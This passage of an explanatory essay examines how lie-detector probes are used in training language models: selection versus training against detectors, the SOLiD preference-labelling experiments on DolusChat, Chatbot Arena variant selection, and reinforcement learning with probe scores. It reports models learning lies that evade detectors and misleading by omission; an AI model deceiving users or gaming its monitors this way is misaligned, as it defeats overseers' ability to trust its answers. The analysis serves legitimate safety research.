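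|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One | 5.6 | 50% |
| Two, with independent errors | 11.1 | 90% |
| Two, where the second passes half of the dishonest models that passed the first | 7.9 | 64% |

The bottom row is probably closer to what a developer would get from two probes fitted to similar lies. Discarding models that fail the test also helps less when the test is weak or few ideas work. If 1% of ideas produce an honest model and honest models are twice as likely to pass as dishonest ones, discarding failures raises the chance of an honest model from 1% to 2%.

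### Whether gradient descent picks at random among passing models

The contrast between 50% and 10% depends on how gradient descent finds a model that passes. If training with a heavy penalty amounted to drawing at random from all the models that do the task well and pass the test, the penalty would also give 50%. Researchers have studied a similar question to explain why neural networks work on new examples. Networks often have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, and many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly but fail on new examples. Yet gradient descent usually finds settings that work on new examples, and researchers disagree about whether it favors such settings or whether they are simply the most common.

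The natural comparison is guess-and-check, which draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) derives how many training examples guess-and-check needs to do well on new data. The number grows with −log p, where p is the chance that a random network computes the correct function. Guess-and-check can therefore do well with few examples if random networks tend to compute simple functions and the correct function is simple.

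Early experiments found that gradient descent behaves much like guess-and-check. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) trained networks on functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Two variants of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, reached particular functions about as often as random sampling among networks with zero training error. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found that the two methods' probabilities of reaching a given function correlated strongly across a range of architectures and datasets. The remaining differences depended on choices such as batch size and learning rate. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues ran guess-and-check and found that the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent, though *Estimating the Probability of Sampling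 a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) notes that the tasks were very simple.

Later work has weakened the case that gradient descent resembles random sampling. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) solves a model of training in which gradient descent settles on a line within the space of weights. Random sampling would land on that line with probability zero, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite. Peleg and Hein repeated the guess-and-check comparison in 2024 with different controls. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025), they found that guess-and-check did worse than gradient descent, especially in wide networks.

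Alexander and colleagues then proved a version of this result for matrix factorization, a simplified network that multiplies several weight matrices. As the network gets wider, guess-and-check does no better on new data than a random network that ignores the training data. Under somewhat narrower assumptions, guess-and-check improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. Gradient descent does well in both cases.

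Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for the conflicting experiments. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training examples, because guess-and-check takes far too long with more. Yang and colleagues used much more data, estimated the proportions by a method borrowed from physics, and found that typical well-fitting networks often matched trained ones. Pakman and colleagues covered the range between, with 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing.

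Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. There were too many possible networks to check them all, so the researchers ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time and steered away from results it had already reached often. They used the networks it visited to estimate how many of those that fit the training data perfectly reached each level of accuracy on new images. Gradient descent's advantage over the typical perfectly fitting network generally shrank as the training data grew.

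The starting point matters more for a truth detector than this dispute suggests. Guess-and-check draws a completely new network each time, and the experiments that compare it with gradient descent train from random weights. A developer who adds a detector penalty late in training starts from a model that already does its task. If that model is dishonest and there is a similar dishonest model that passes the detector, gradient descent will probably reach that one first, even if many honest models elsewhere would also pass. This supports MacDermott's 10% chance of an honest model when the penalty is added late. When the penalty applies from the first step, gradient descent has more freedom in where it ends up, so the chance could be well above 10%, though experiments on small image classifiers aren't enough to estimate how far above.

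### What the 50% depends on

MacDermott's developer keeps the first model that passes rather than the one with the best score. If one training run in a hundred produces a dishonest model that scores better than any honest one, such models make up at most 5.6% of those kept under this rule. A developer who instead trains 20 models and keeps the best scorer gets one of these dishonest models 18% of the time. Training runs are expensive enough to limit this kind of search, but checkpoints are nearly free, so a developer can easily compare hundreds.

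The developer must also be willing to keep training new models until one passes. If the developer can afford only three runs, all three models fail 55% of the time. If the developer then releases the last model anyway, the overall chance of releasing an honest model is 23%. Nearly all of that chance comes from cases where a model passed, since a model that fails is honest only 1.2% of the time.

More seriously, runs tend to succeed or fail together. The same few people may have thought of all the ideas on the list, and the models may share an architecture and most of their training data. If honesty is hard to achieve for some common reason, that reason affects every run. Each failure is then evidence that the whole list is bad, so a later pass deserves less trust.

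Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that half the ideas work, and a four-in-five chance that none do. The average success rate is still 10%, and the test is just as accurate.

| Attempt on which a model first passes | Honest, if runs are independent | Honest, if runs share their difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 16% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |

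After four failures, a model that passes is no more likely to be honest than an untested model was at the start. A developer who keeps going until a model passes ends up with an honest one only 18% of the time, because in the bad case a dishonest model always passes eventually. A developer who gives up after two failures has a model to release only 30% of the time, but it is honest in 45% of those cases.

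Checkpoints of a single run are an extreme example because neighboring checkpoints share all their training up to the last few hundred updates, so if one is dishonest, the next probably is too. A developer who finds one passing checkpoint among 50 failures has most likely found the one where the detector was least able to detect lies. Choosing among checkpoints makes more sense when the developer knows that honesty changed during the run, for example because a late stage of training taught the model to flatter users.

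### When training on the detector gives better odds

A reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic but disputes the idea that selection is always the better use of a detector. It starts from Bayes' rule in the form of odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds of honesty before × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | dishonest).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass counts as evidence of honesty. In MacDermott's example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns 1 to 9 odds that a model is honest into even odds. Training against the detector can change both factors. It usually lowers the likelihood ratio, since dishonest models learn to pass, but it may also raise the share of models that are honest.

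Suppose training against the detector raises the share of honest models from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless, so that every model passes and the likelihood ratio is 1. The final model is then honest 60% of the time, compared with 50% under selection, and training takes one run instead of 5.6. MacDermott's 10% assumes that the test becomes useless and the base rate doesn't change. If the test keeps some of its value after training, the base rate doesn't have to rise as much. With a likelihood ratio of 3, a base rate of 25% gives a model that passes an even chance of being honest.

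The likelihood ratio can also fall below 1. If honest models admit their mistakes and the detector tends to flag such admissions, then after training, 90% of dishonest models might pass the test but only 45% of honest ones. With a 60% base rate of honesty, discarding models that fail would lower the chance of keeping an honest one to 43%, so the developer would do better to keep the first model.

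Even if a dishonest model that passes the detector is close to one that fails, a penalty's effect on either factor also depends on the rest of the training objective. A small penalty will barely change the model if the rest of the objective scores the failing version much higher, but it can be enough to move the model from failing to passing if the two score about the same. FAR.AI found that training with a sensitive detector made models more honest, which is evidence that the base rate can rise. However, its insensitive detectors left models deceptive, so the case of 60% is possible but not typical.

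Timing could also matter, because a weak model early in training may be unable to evade a test that it could easily evade later. If its habits then persist, an early penalty could raise the base rate more than a late one. Early checkpoints may also be better candidates for selection. If a verdict halfway through training were as accurate as one at the end, the developer could stop failing runs there, and the average compute needed would fall from 5.6 full runs to 3.3. This saving would not help if honest models became dishonest in the second half of training.

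A developer with two detectors also faces a less stark choice, because they can train against one and keep the other for testing. Suppose the detectors' errors are independent, and training against the first raises the base rate of honesty to 60% while the second keeps its likelihood ratio of 9. Models that pass the second test are then honest 93% of the time, and getting one takes an average of 1.7 runs. Using both detectors only to discard models gives 90% after an average of 11.1 runs. However, if training against the first detector also weakens the second, so that its ratio falls below 6, models that pass are honest less than 90% of the time, and the only remaining advantage over discarding is that it takes fewer runs.

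### How selection turns into training

MacDermott's developer draws each new idea at random, regardless of earlier results. Most real developers would instead look at the prompts on which the model lied, remove a dataset or change a reward, and try again. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests using detectors in roughly this way, iterating or even training against them to study methods for preventing or removing misalignment. It says this is more useful the more robust the detector is.

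A drop in flags doesn't by itself show that a new training recipe has removed the lies, but the developer's reason for the change can help in judging whether it has. Removing data that rewarded flattery should reduce flattery, but there is no similar reason to expect fewer lies from a learning rate change that happens to lower the number of flags.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the chance of success on the next attempt depends on how far the developer rolls training back and on what the evaluation revealed about why the model failed. Restarting from random weights gives a new draw. Going back a few thousand steps and adjusting the data gives a model close to the one that failed, and in MacDermott's example, the dishonest models that pass are also close to the failed one.

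Automated search can increase the selection pressure further. Random search chooses hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate or the mix of data) without using earlier results, so its runs are fairly close to independent draws. Bayesian optimization predicts the detector's score from the settings and tries those with the best predictions, so each verdict affects the next attempt. Population-based training copies the weights of the best-scoring models, alters their settings slightly, and trains them further. Each new model therefore inherits whatever helped its parent pass, including any tendency to tell lies that the detector misses. If the search keeps the best tenth of models in each generation and they pass on their traits perfectly, five generations can make a kind of model 100,000 times as common.

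Evolution strategies apply this to the weights directly. They try many small random changes to the weights, see which ones improve the score, and move the weights in the average direction of the better changes. With enough random changes, that average points almost the same way as the gradient, so the result is close to training against the detector by backpropagation, even though nobody has differentiated the detector. Methods in this range become more dangerous as each verdict has more influence on the next model.

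### Wearing out a test by using it repeatedly

Even a detector without blind spots can mislead a developer who keeps using the same prompts. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally honest, and the detector flags 10% of each one's answers in the long run. If the developer tests each checkpoint on its own 500 prompts, the lowest flag rate will average about 7.5%. On new prompts, that checkpoint's rate will go back to 10%.

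Statisticians can correct for this if they know in advance which models the developer will test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why correction is harder when earlier results influence later choices. A holdout set is a portion of the data that researchers keep out of training to check the result. Its estimates are reliable only as long as the model doesn't depend on it. Tuning hyperparameters or deciding when to stop training by the holdout score creates such a dependence. Dwork and colleagues cite an older simulation by Freedman, who selected the variables that seemed to predict an outcome and then ran a regression on the same data. The regression showed convincing relationships where none existed.

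One of their results bounds the chance that quirks of the holdout set mislead the developer, based on how much the developer has learned from it. If all the earlier verdicts or scores fit into k bits, the developer has seen one of at most 2^k possible histories. If the chance of being misled at the next step is β for any history fixed in advance, it is at most 2^k × β for the actual history. For ten pass-or-fail verdicts and β of one in a million, the bound is about 0.1%. For ten scores recorded to about three decimal places, k is roughly 100 and the bound is far above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

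This gives a reason, unrelated to gradients, to prefer MacDermott's rule. A developer who sees only verdicts and stops at the first pass learns nothing before each new attempt except that the earlier ones failed, so they could have written down the whole sequence of recipes in advance. The risk over ten attempts is then at most ten times β, even if the recipes get more sophisticated after each failure. If the developer looks at the individual flagged answers, this bound is no longer guaranteed, but those answers are also what they most need to find the cause.

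Dwork and colleagues also propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which researchers use to check measurements, such as a model's accuracy, against the holdout set. If a measurement is roughly the same on the training data and the holdout set, Thresholdout only confirms that they agree. Otherwise, it returns a value with random noise added. The number of measurements it can safely check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number found to be overfitted grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a simpler design that returns only yes or no and can handle a wider range of hypotheses.

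All of these methods can ensure that a model with few flags on the test set would also have few flags on new prompts of the same kind. But they don't protect against the detector's errors. If a model has few flags because the detector misses its lies, the detector will miss them on the new prompts too.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers already use outside scores to choose among finished models. One much-debated case is Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test several unreleased variants and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released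 Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues note that developers commonly finish with several candidates of similar overall quality but different strengths, and that a clear leaderboard lead can decide which one they release. Even if the models are equally good, the best of several noisy scores is higher on average than a typical one. To measure this effect, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

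The experiment with identical copies is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are also hard to rely on, because the paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place but about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

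LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds about 11 points, and that the gain fades as new votes arrive. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates two effects that the simulation had combined. One is picking a variant that was merely lucky, an error that shrinks with more votes. The other is picking a variant that users do prefer, which is the purpose of a benchmark.

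LMArena has the better argument about the size of the luck. But the second effect is harmless only if the score measures what the developer wants. A developer may choose the variant that really does get the fewest flags from a truth detector, with no luck involved, and still end up with the one whose lies the detector misses. When a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena's remedy was to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Measuring a detector's flag rate again on new prompts would serve the same purpose.

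Private testing also gave companies data for training their next models. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the site's prompts with one private variant and 19.4% with three. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark resembling the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and a language model as its judge, so the gain is weak evidence of how real users would vote. For a developer who relies on an automated detector, though, ArenaHard is a closer comparison than user votes, because its judge is also automated. The model's score doubled after it trained on similar questions, even though it never trained on the judge's verdicts.

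## Using the detector to label preference data

A developer can also use the detector to help label which answer in each preference pair is better. The model never receives the detector's score, but it trains on labels that the score influenced. This links the detector more closely to the weights than discarding failed models does, because every output of the detector on the training data now affects the weight updates.

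Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a scheme of this kind called SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector), which is meant to save money on reviewers. Cheap reviewers, such as non-experts or small models, may prefer a plausible lie to an awkward truth, and reviewers who can tell the difference are expensive. A FAR.AI talk, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, estimates that closely checking one coding agent's transcript could cost thousands of dollars.

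### How SOLiD stretches a few trusted labels

The developer first pays for trusted labels on a small set of answers and fits a probe to them. The probe then scores every answer in a much larger set. Answers it flags go to an expensive reviewer, and the rest go to a cheap one. The developer then trains the model on preference pairs made from the reviewers' judgements.

The probe is a frozen-copy detector because it acts only at the labelling step and reads the original model's activations. The model in training can still learn to write the kinds of answer that passed the probe, and Cundy and Gleave point out that the labels give it an incentive to do so. The cheap reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth, so the labels rank an undetected lie highest.

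The number of expensive reviews depends on how common lies are. If a share f of the answers are lies, the probe needs n lies to learn from, and the developer has N answers to label, the total is

n/f + N × (TPR × f + FPR × (1 − f)),

where TPR and FPR are the probe's true and false positive rates. For 120,000 answers, half of them lies, Cundy and Gleave take n as 3,000, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, which gives 54,600 reviews. The same number of random spot checks would catch about 46% of the lies, so the probe's advantage is modest. It grows when lies are rare and the probe is cheap to train. If 10% of the answers are lies and a probe trained on 300 examples catches 80% of them at an FPR of 5%, the developer needs 18,000 reviews. Random checks on that scale would catch only 15%.

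### DolusChat and its simulated reviewers

To test the scheme, Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations written by commercial language models. Each conversation gives an assistant several facts, including something it has a motive to hide, and a question related to it. The dataset includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one for each question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. They used 5% of the conversations for the probe, 5% for the final evaluation and the rest for preference learning. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993.

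No human reviewed the pairs. Cundy and Gleave simulated both kinds of reviewer with fixed rewards: +2 for an undetected lie, +1 for a true answer and −1 for a detected lie. They then chose the preferred answer in each pair at random, with

P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth)).

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie beats it 12% of the time. Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies, but this seems to be a slip, since their formula yields 12% and in *Avoiding AI Deception* the truth wins 88% of these comparisons.

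Averaged over all pairs, these labels favor the truth whenever the detector's true positive rate is above 38%. A model that couldn't distinguish the lies the detector misses from the ones it catches would gain nothing on average by lying at any true positive rate used in the experiments.

### GRPO and DPO

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods on the same labels. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the fixed pairs, making each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The model generates no new answers during training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) first trains a reward model on the pairs. The model being trained then generates eight answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the answers that score above their group's average more probable. A full run used 150,000 answers, so the model had many chances to produce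 a lie that the reward model scored highly.

GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers once the detector's true positive rate fell below roughly 70 to 75%. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got weaker but stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. The third column follows from the reward formula.

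| Method | Detector's true positive rate | Pairs in which the labels prefer the lie | Lies among the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |

The original model lied in 22% of its answers, so labelling with a sensitive detector left it more honest than it had been.

In the first row, the labels favored the truthful response in 62% of pairs, but the trained model lied almost all the time. The reward model must have learned to recognize some of the lies that the probe passed, and GRPO moved the model towards them. DPO's results stay closer to the labels' average preference. Cundy and Gleave take this as a sign that DPO learned how often the labels favor lies but largely failed to learn which lies they favor.

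They tested this explanation by training a stronger reward model on the exact rewards, so that its scores reflected whether the detector had flagged each lie. As expected, GRPO then stayed deceptive at higher detector rates, up to about 75%. With the ordinary reward model, the switch came at about 60% in this comparison but at 70 to 75% in their main results, so its exact position is uncertain.

The stronger reward model correctly identified about 55% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was 70%, and about 35% when it was 88%. Over the same range, the trained model's lying rate fell from about 90% to about 25%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's modest decline in recognizing lies can explain such a large drop. One possible reason is that GRPO only needs to find one kind of lie that reliably passes, because the model can use it on nearly every prompt.

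A better detector also gives the reward model fewer examples of undetected lies to learn from. Of the 58,500 preference pairs, about 25,000 contain an undetected lie at a true positive rate of 57%, but only about 2,900 do at 95%. The honesty at 95% may therefore depend on the reward model learning too slowly to make use of 2,900 examples. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to need fewer examples.

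The evidence for DPO's safety has a similar weakness. DPO usually does somewhat worse than GRPO-like methods at learning preferences in general, so the models it trained may be honest partly because they were optimized less strongly. The preference pairs were also fixed and written by other models. A developer who kept collecting new pairs from the model during training would bring back some of the exploration that made GRPO-trained models deceptive.

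### The penalty for leaving the reference model

GRPO maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which here is the original model after fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Developers normally include this penalty to keep the text fluent. Cundy and Gleave found that it also limited deception, at least when the detector was mediocre.

With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, about 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the rate of lying fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 91%, β made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave conclude that the penalty kept the model honest with the weaker detector, while with the stronger one the reward model had not learned to recognize the few lies that the detector missed. For DPO with a detector that caught about 90% of lies, lying stayed below 10% even when β was extremely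 low.

The penalty keeps the model close to the reference whether or not the reference is honest. It worked here because fine-tuning on the preferred answers hadn't taught the reference model to lie much. A strong penalty also limits what else the model can learn. DolusChat can't be used to measure how much, because it doesn't measure whether one honest answer is more helpful than another. Developers also can't count on having a strong penalty, since Cundy and Gleave note that training for reasoning models uses increasingly low values of β. In their own runs at β = 0.001, the model gave every answer in the same template.

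### Where the passing lies scored

Answers from the model trained with the 57% detector almost always scored below the threshold used in its training, so the detector rarely flagged them. But many still scored far higher than the truthful answers in DolusChat. Lowering the threshold would have caught many of the lies, but also produced more false positives. When Cundy and Gleave applied one fixed threshold to all the GRPO models, set to catch about 80% of DolusChat's lies, it caught more answers from models trained with weaker detectors. These models had learned to score below the threshold used in their training, and training did little to push their scores lower than that.

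The ranking thus partly survived, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The truthful answers in the comparison came from the dataset, not from the trained model, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in writing style. The DPO model from the table supports this suspicion, because its scores were also well above those of DolusChat's truthful answers even though 85% of its answers were true. For that model, a lower threshold would mostly have flagged honest answers.

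*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a later study from FAR.AI, tested whether training had changed the models' activations in a way that hid lies from the original probe. The researchers fitted new probes to the activations of trained models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and counted the undetected lies again. At every detector rate, the new counts matched the old ones within the variation between runs. This suggests that the lies escaped detection because of what the models wrote. However, the researchers trained the new probes on the same dataset as the original, and a probe trained on labelled examples of the undetected lies might have caught more.

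### Up to 405 billion parameters

The same study tested SOLiD on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. The effect of size was hard to predict because larger models have more accurate probes but also make better reward models, which could learn the detector's gaps from fewer examples. To compare sizes fairly, the researchers adjusted β continuously during training so that every model ended at a KL divergence of about 0.15 from its reference. Runs with a fixed β gave similar results, although the final KL divergences varied widely.

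At a detector true positive rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama. The decline was statistically robust for Llama at true positive rates of 80% and above. Qwen showed a similar but noisier trend, which was clear only at the highest rates. The largest Llama's result comes from a single run evaluated on 200 prompts, so chance alone could move it by about five percentage points either way.

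The 14% covers only lies that scored below 0.999, the cut-off the researchers used for every model to count a lie as undetected. This cut-off is much more lenient than the labelling threshold, so the 99% detector would have flagged some of these lies during labelling. The 14% excludes lies that scored above 0.999, though these were generally rare when the labelling detector was sensitive.

Much of the trend was also present before SOLiD training, when the smallest models deceived in around 80% of their answers, partly because they made up facts, and the largest deceived in less than 20%. The largest Llama was already fairly honest, so the scheme may have mostly prevented biased reviewers from making it worse. But at detector rates of 90% and above, the larger models told fewer undetected lies after reinforcement learning than before it, so the scheme did more than preserve the reference models'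 honesty.

In most groups of runs, two factors predicted the final rate of undetected lies about equally well: how often the reward model scored undetected lies above honest answers, and how deceptive the reference model already was. With detectors that caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models favored undetected lies more strongly, as the researchers had feared, but the greater honesty of the larger reference models made up for it. The favorable trend might therefore not extend to a larger model that starts out more deceptive.

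### False positives on unfamiliar data

In these experiments the probe usually learned from the same kind of conversation that it later labelled. A developer may not have trusted labels for the task at hand. The researchers therefore also trained probes on two other datasets and used them to label DolusChat. MASK contains about 1,000 examples in which a prompt presses the model to deceive, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives these false positive rates at a true positive rate of 90%:

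| Probe's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43 to 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | not tested |

Models trained with the transferred probes had about as little undetected deception as those trained with the original probe, but the transferred probes could make SOLiD too expensive to use. If 100 of 1,000 answers were lies, the expensive reviewers would check about 107 answers with the DolusChat probe for Qwen, and between 477 and 693 with the MASK probe. The comparison also makes the transferred probes look better than they would in practice, because the researchers could measure the 90% detection rate on labelled DolusChat answers. A developer with no labels for the new task wouldn't know where to set the threshold.

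Even a change in which model writes the answers can cause this problem. The researchers had Llama models write their own truthful and deceptive answers to the DolusChat prompts, then labelled them with a probe trained on the original answers, which commercial models had written. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful answers as deceptive at high true positive rates. Training the probe on the model's own answers largely fixed this.

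A variant called SOLiD-Defer stops using the expensive reviewers once the probe is trained and gives every flagged answer a reward of −1. In Cundy and Gleave's main setting, this would save 48,600 reviews. But false positives then affect the training signal, because a truthful answer that is flagged gets the same reward as a lie that is flagged. Cundy and Gleave saw lying increase again in one run at a true positive rate of about 95%, and suspected that the reward model was learning the detector's behavior from the false positives.

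The later study did not reproduce this, even when it trained the 8-billion-parameter model with a MASK probe that flagged about half of DolusChat's truthful answers. The damage may be limited because, if the probe flags 99% of lies and, independently, half of truths, the labels still rank the truthful answer higher in about 69% of pairs, compared with about 88% under standard SOLiD. The researchers also suggest, but didn't test, that the probe may flag plainly honest answers less often than ambiguous ones, so the labels would reward plain honesty.

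### Contrived conversations and unprompted lies

Nearly all the evidence on SOLiD comes from DolusChat, where every lie conflicts with facts stated in the conversation. A monitor that only reads the text can therefore find these lies, and according to the scaling study, such monitors would probably beat probes on this data. SOLiD remains untested on lies about things only the model knows, where a probe would be most useful. Every DolusChat pair also contrasts a truth with a lie, whereas most comparisons in real preference data have nothing to do with honesty.

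The simulated reviewers are unrealistic. The cheap ones prefer an undetected lie 73% of the time, however clumsy it is, although real people would see through some lies. The expensive ones always know whether a flagged answer is a lie, but a real expert might miss a subtle lie, which would then earn a good reward even though the detector had caught it.

The measured rate of lying after training also depends on the judge's instructions. Both studies used GPT-4o as the judge, but the later one gave it stricter instructions that also covered misleading omissions. In 200 answers from a model trained with a 70% detector, GPT-4o found lies in 57.5% with the older instructions and 74% with the stricter ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disputed answers without seeing either verdict called 28 of them deceptive. Cundy and Gleave's rates of lying are therefore probably too low for some of their models.

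The most serious limit is that the probe misses most lies the model was not instructed to tell. When the Llama models wrote their own answers, most of the deceptive ones came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, but a few hundred did not. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that the probe flagged only 9% of these uninstructed lies for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. The probes ranked uninstructed lies as more deceptive than truthful answers to the same prompts only 53 to 72% of the time, compared with 90 to 100% for instructed lies.

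The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unprompted lies are subtle and some disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. A few may not be lies at all. But the models trained with a weak detector also tended to mislead by omission and understatement, so catching lies like these matters most. If a preference dataset consisted of truths paired with such lies, a probe that caught 9% of the lies would still leave the lie labeled as preferred in about two thirds of pairs. A model trained on those labels would then learn to lie even if it couldn't tell which lies the probe misses.

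## Reinforcement learning with the detector's score as reward

A detector that labels preference data scores a set of answers once, before training. In reinforcement learning, it scores every answer the model writes during training, and each score affects the next update. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO runs were similar, but their reward came from a reward model trained on the detector's labels. Here the detector's score is all or part of the reward, though it still affects the weights only indirectly.

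### How the score reaches the weights

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y to a prompt, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward J is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all possible answers. Training changes each weight in the direction that raises J, and if only π depends on the weights, that direction is the sum of r(y)·∇π(y). Nobody can compute this sum over every possible answer. But ∇π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself writes:

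∇J = average of (r(y) − b)·∇log π(y).

The baseline b is any number that doesn't depend on the answer. Subtracting it makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It doesn't change the estimate's average, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so ∇log π(y) averages to zero. In GRPO, b is the average reward of the group of answers to the same prompt.

The formula contains no derivative of r. It is exact with a frozen-copy detector, because the score then depends only on the words of the answer. Training can raise the expected reward only by changing which answers the model produces.

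With a live detector, r also depends on the weights. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) derives the full gradient for such cases. This gradient has a second term, the average of ∇r(y), which measures how changing the weights would change the score of an answer whose words stay the same. Standard reinforcement learning omits this term and treats each answer's score as independent of the weights.

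The activations can change during training even when no gradient passes through the detector. At any one moment, the text and the weights together determine the activations, so two identical answers to a prompt get the same score and the update can't favor one over the other. But every update also changes the weights, and with them the activations for the next batch. If the change happens to let some lies pass the detector, the next update makes those lies more probable and may push the activations further in the same direction. If the detector instead reads activations from a frozen copy of the model, updates can't shift the activations it scores for a given text.

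### Selection with a memory

Reinforcement learning is not bound by the factor-of-n cap on best-of-n, for the same reason that repeated rounds of selection and training are not. Each batch comes from the model that the previous updates produced, so small preferences compound.

An idealized version of training shows how fast this happens. Each step multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(0.1r), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The starting model is the one from the best-of-n example, which tells the truth 80% of the time and gives an evasive lie once in a thousand answers. The rewards are those used by Cundy and Gleave, with 1 for a truth, 2 for an undetected lie and −1 for a detected one.

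| Steps | Evasive lies | All lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 96% | 96% |

Each training step makes evasive lies only about 11% more common relative to truths. Compared with the start, the model looks far more honest after 20 steps, but it lies more after 53. Best-of-n would need about 3,350 draws per answer to return evasive lies as often as the model does after 100 steps.

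The evasive lies outcompete other passing answers here because they earn extra reward from something other than the detector. If every passing answer earned the same reward, evasive lies would level off at 0.12% of answers, as they did under the rule of keeping the first answer that passes. Rewarding the detector's exact score instead of a pass brings the problem back whenever some lies score better than the truth.

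The idealized version also assumes that the model finds the evasive lie. A run of 400 steps with 256 answers each samples 102,400 answers, so a kind of lie that occurs once in a million answers has about a 10% chance of appearing. The LessWrong post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes this pattern in a coding task, where the subtle ways of cheating that a probe would be most useful for catching almost never appeared, so training didn't reinforce them. But reinforcing a common, slightly evasive lie can make a related, more evasive one less rare, which weakens this protection.

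### Rewarding corrections of false claims

The hallucination work of Prasad and colleagues, whose probes also appeared in the section on best-of-n, is the most successful published use of probe scores as a reward. They trained the same Gemma model for 360 steps to respond better to the claims that the detection probes flagged. The reward was a second probe's estimate of whether the response had resolved the problem, multiplied by the original Gemma's grades for legibility and for staying on topic. The reward probes scored each response using the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

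The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original, but only with the detection probes running and the best of 32 responses chosen for each flagged claim. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The corrections themselves accounted for the other 13. The original model, without reinforcement learning, hallucinated roughly 31% less when it ran with the same probes and inserted corrections, so training and best-of-32 selection together account for roughly 27 points.

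Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the improvement didn't come from saying less. Gemini rated its answers better than the original model's in 50.9% of blind comparisons. Most standard benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

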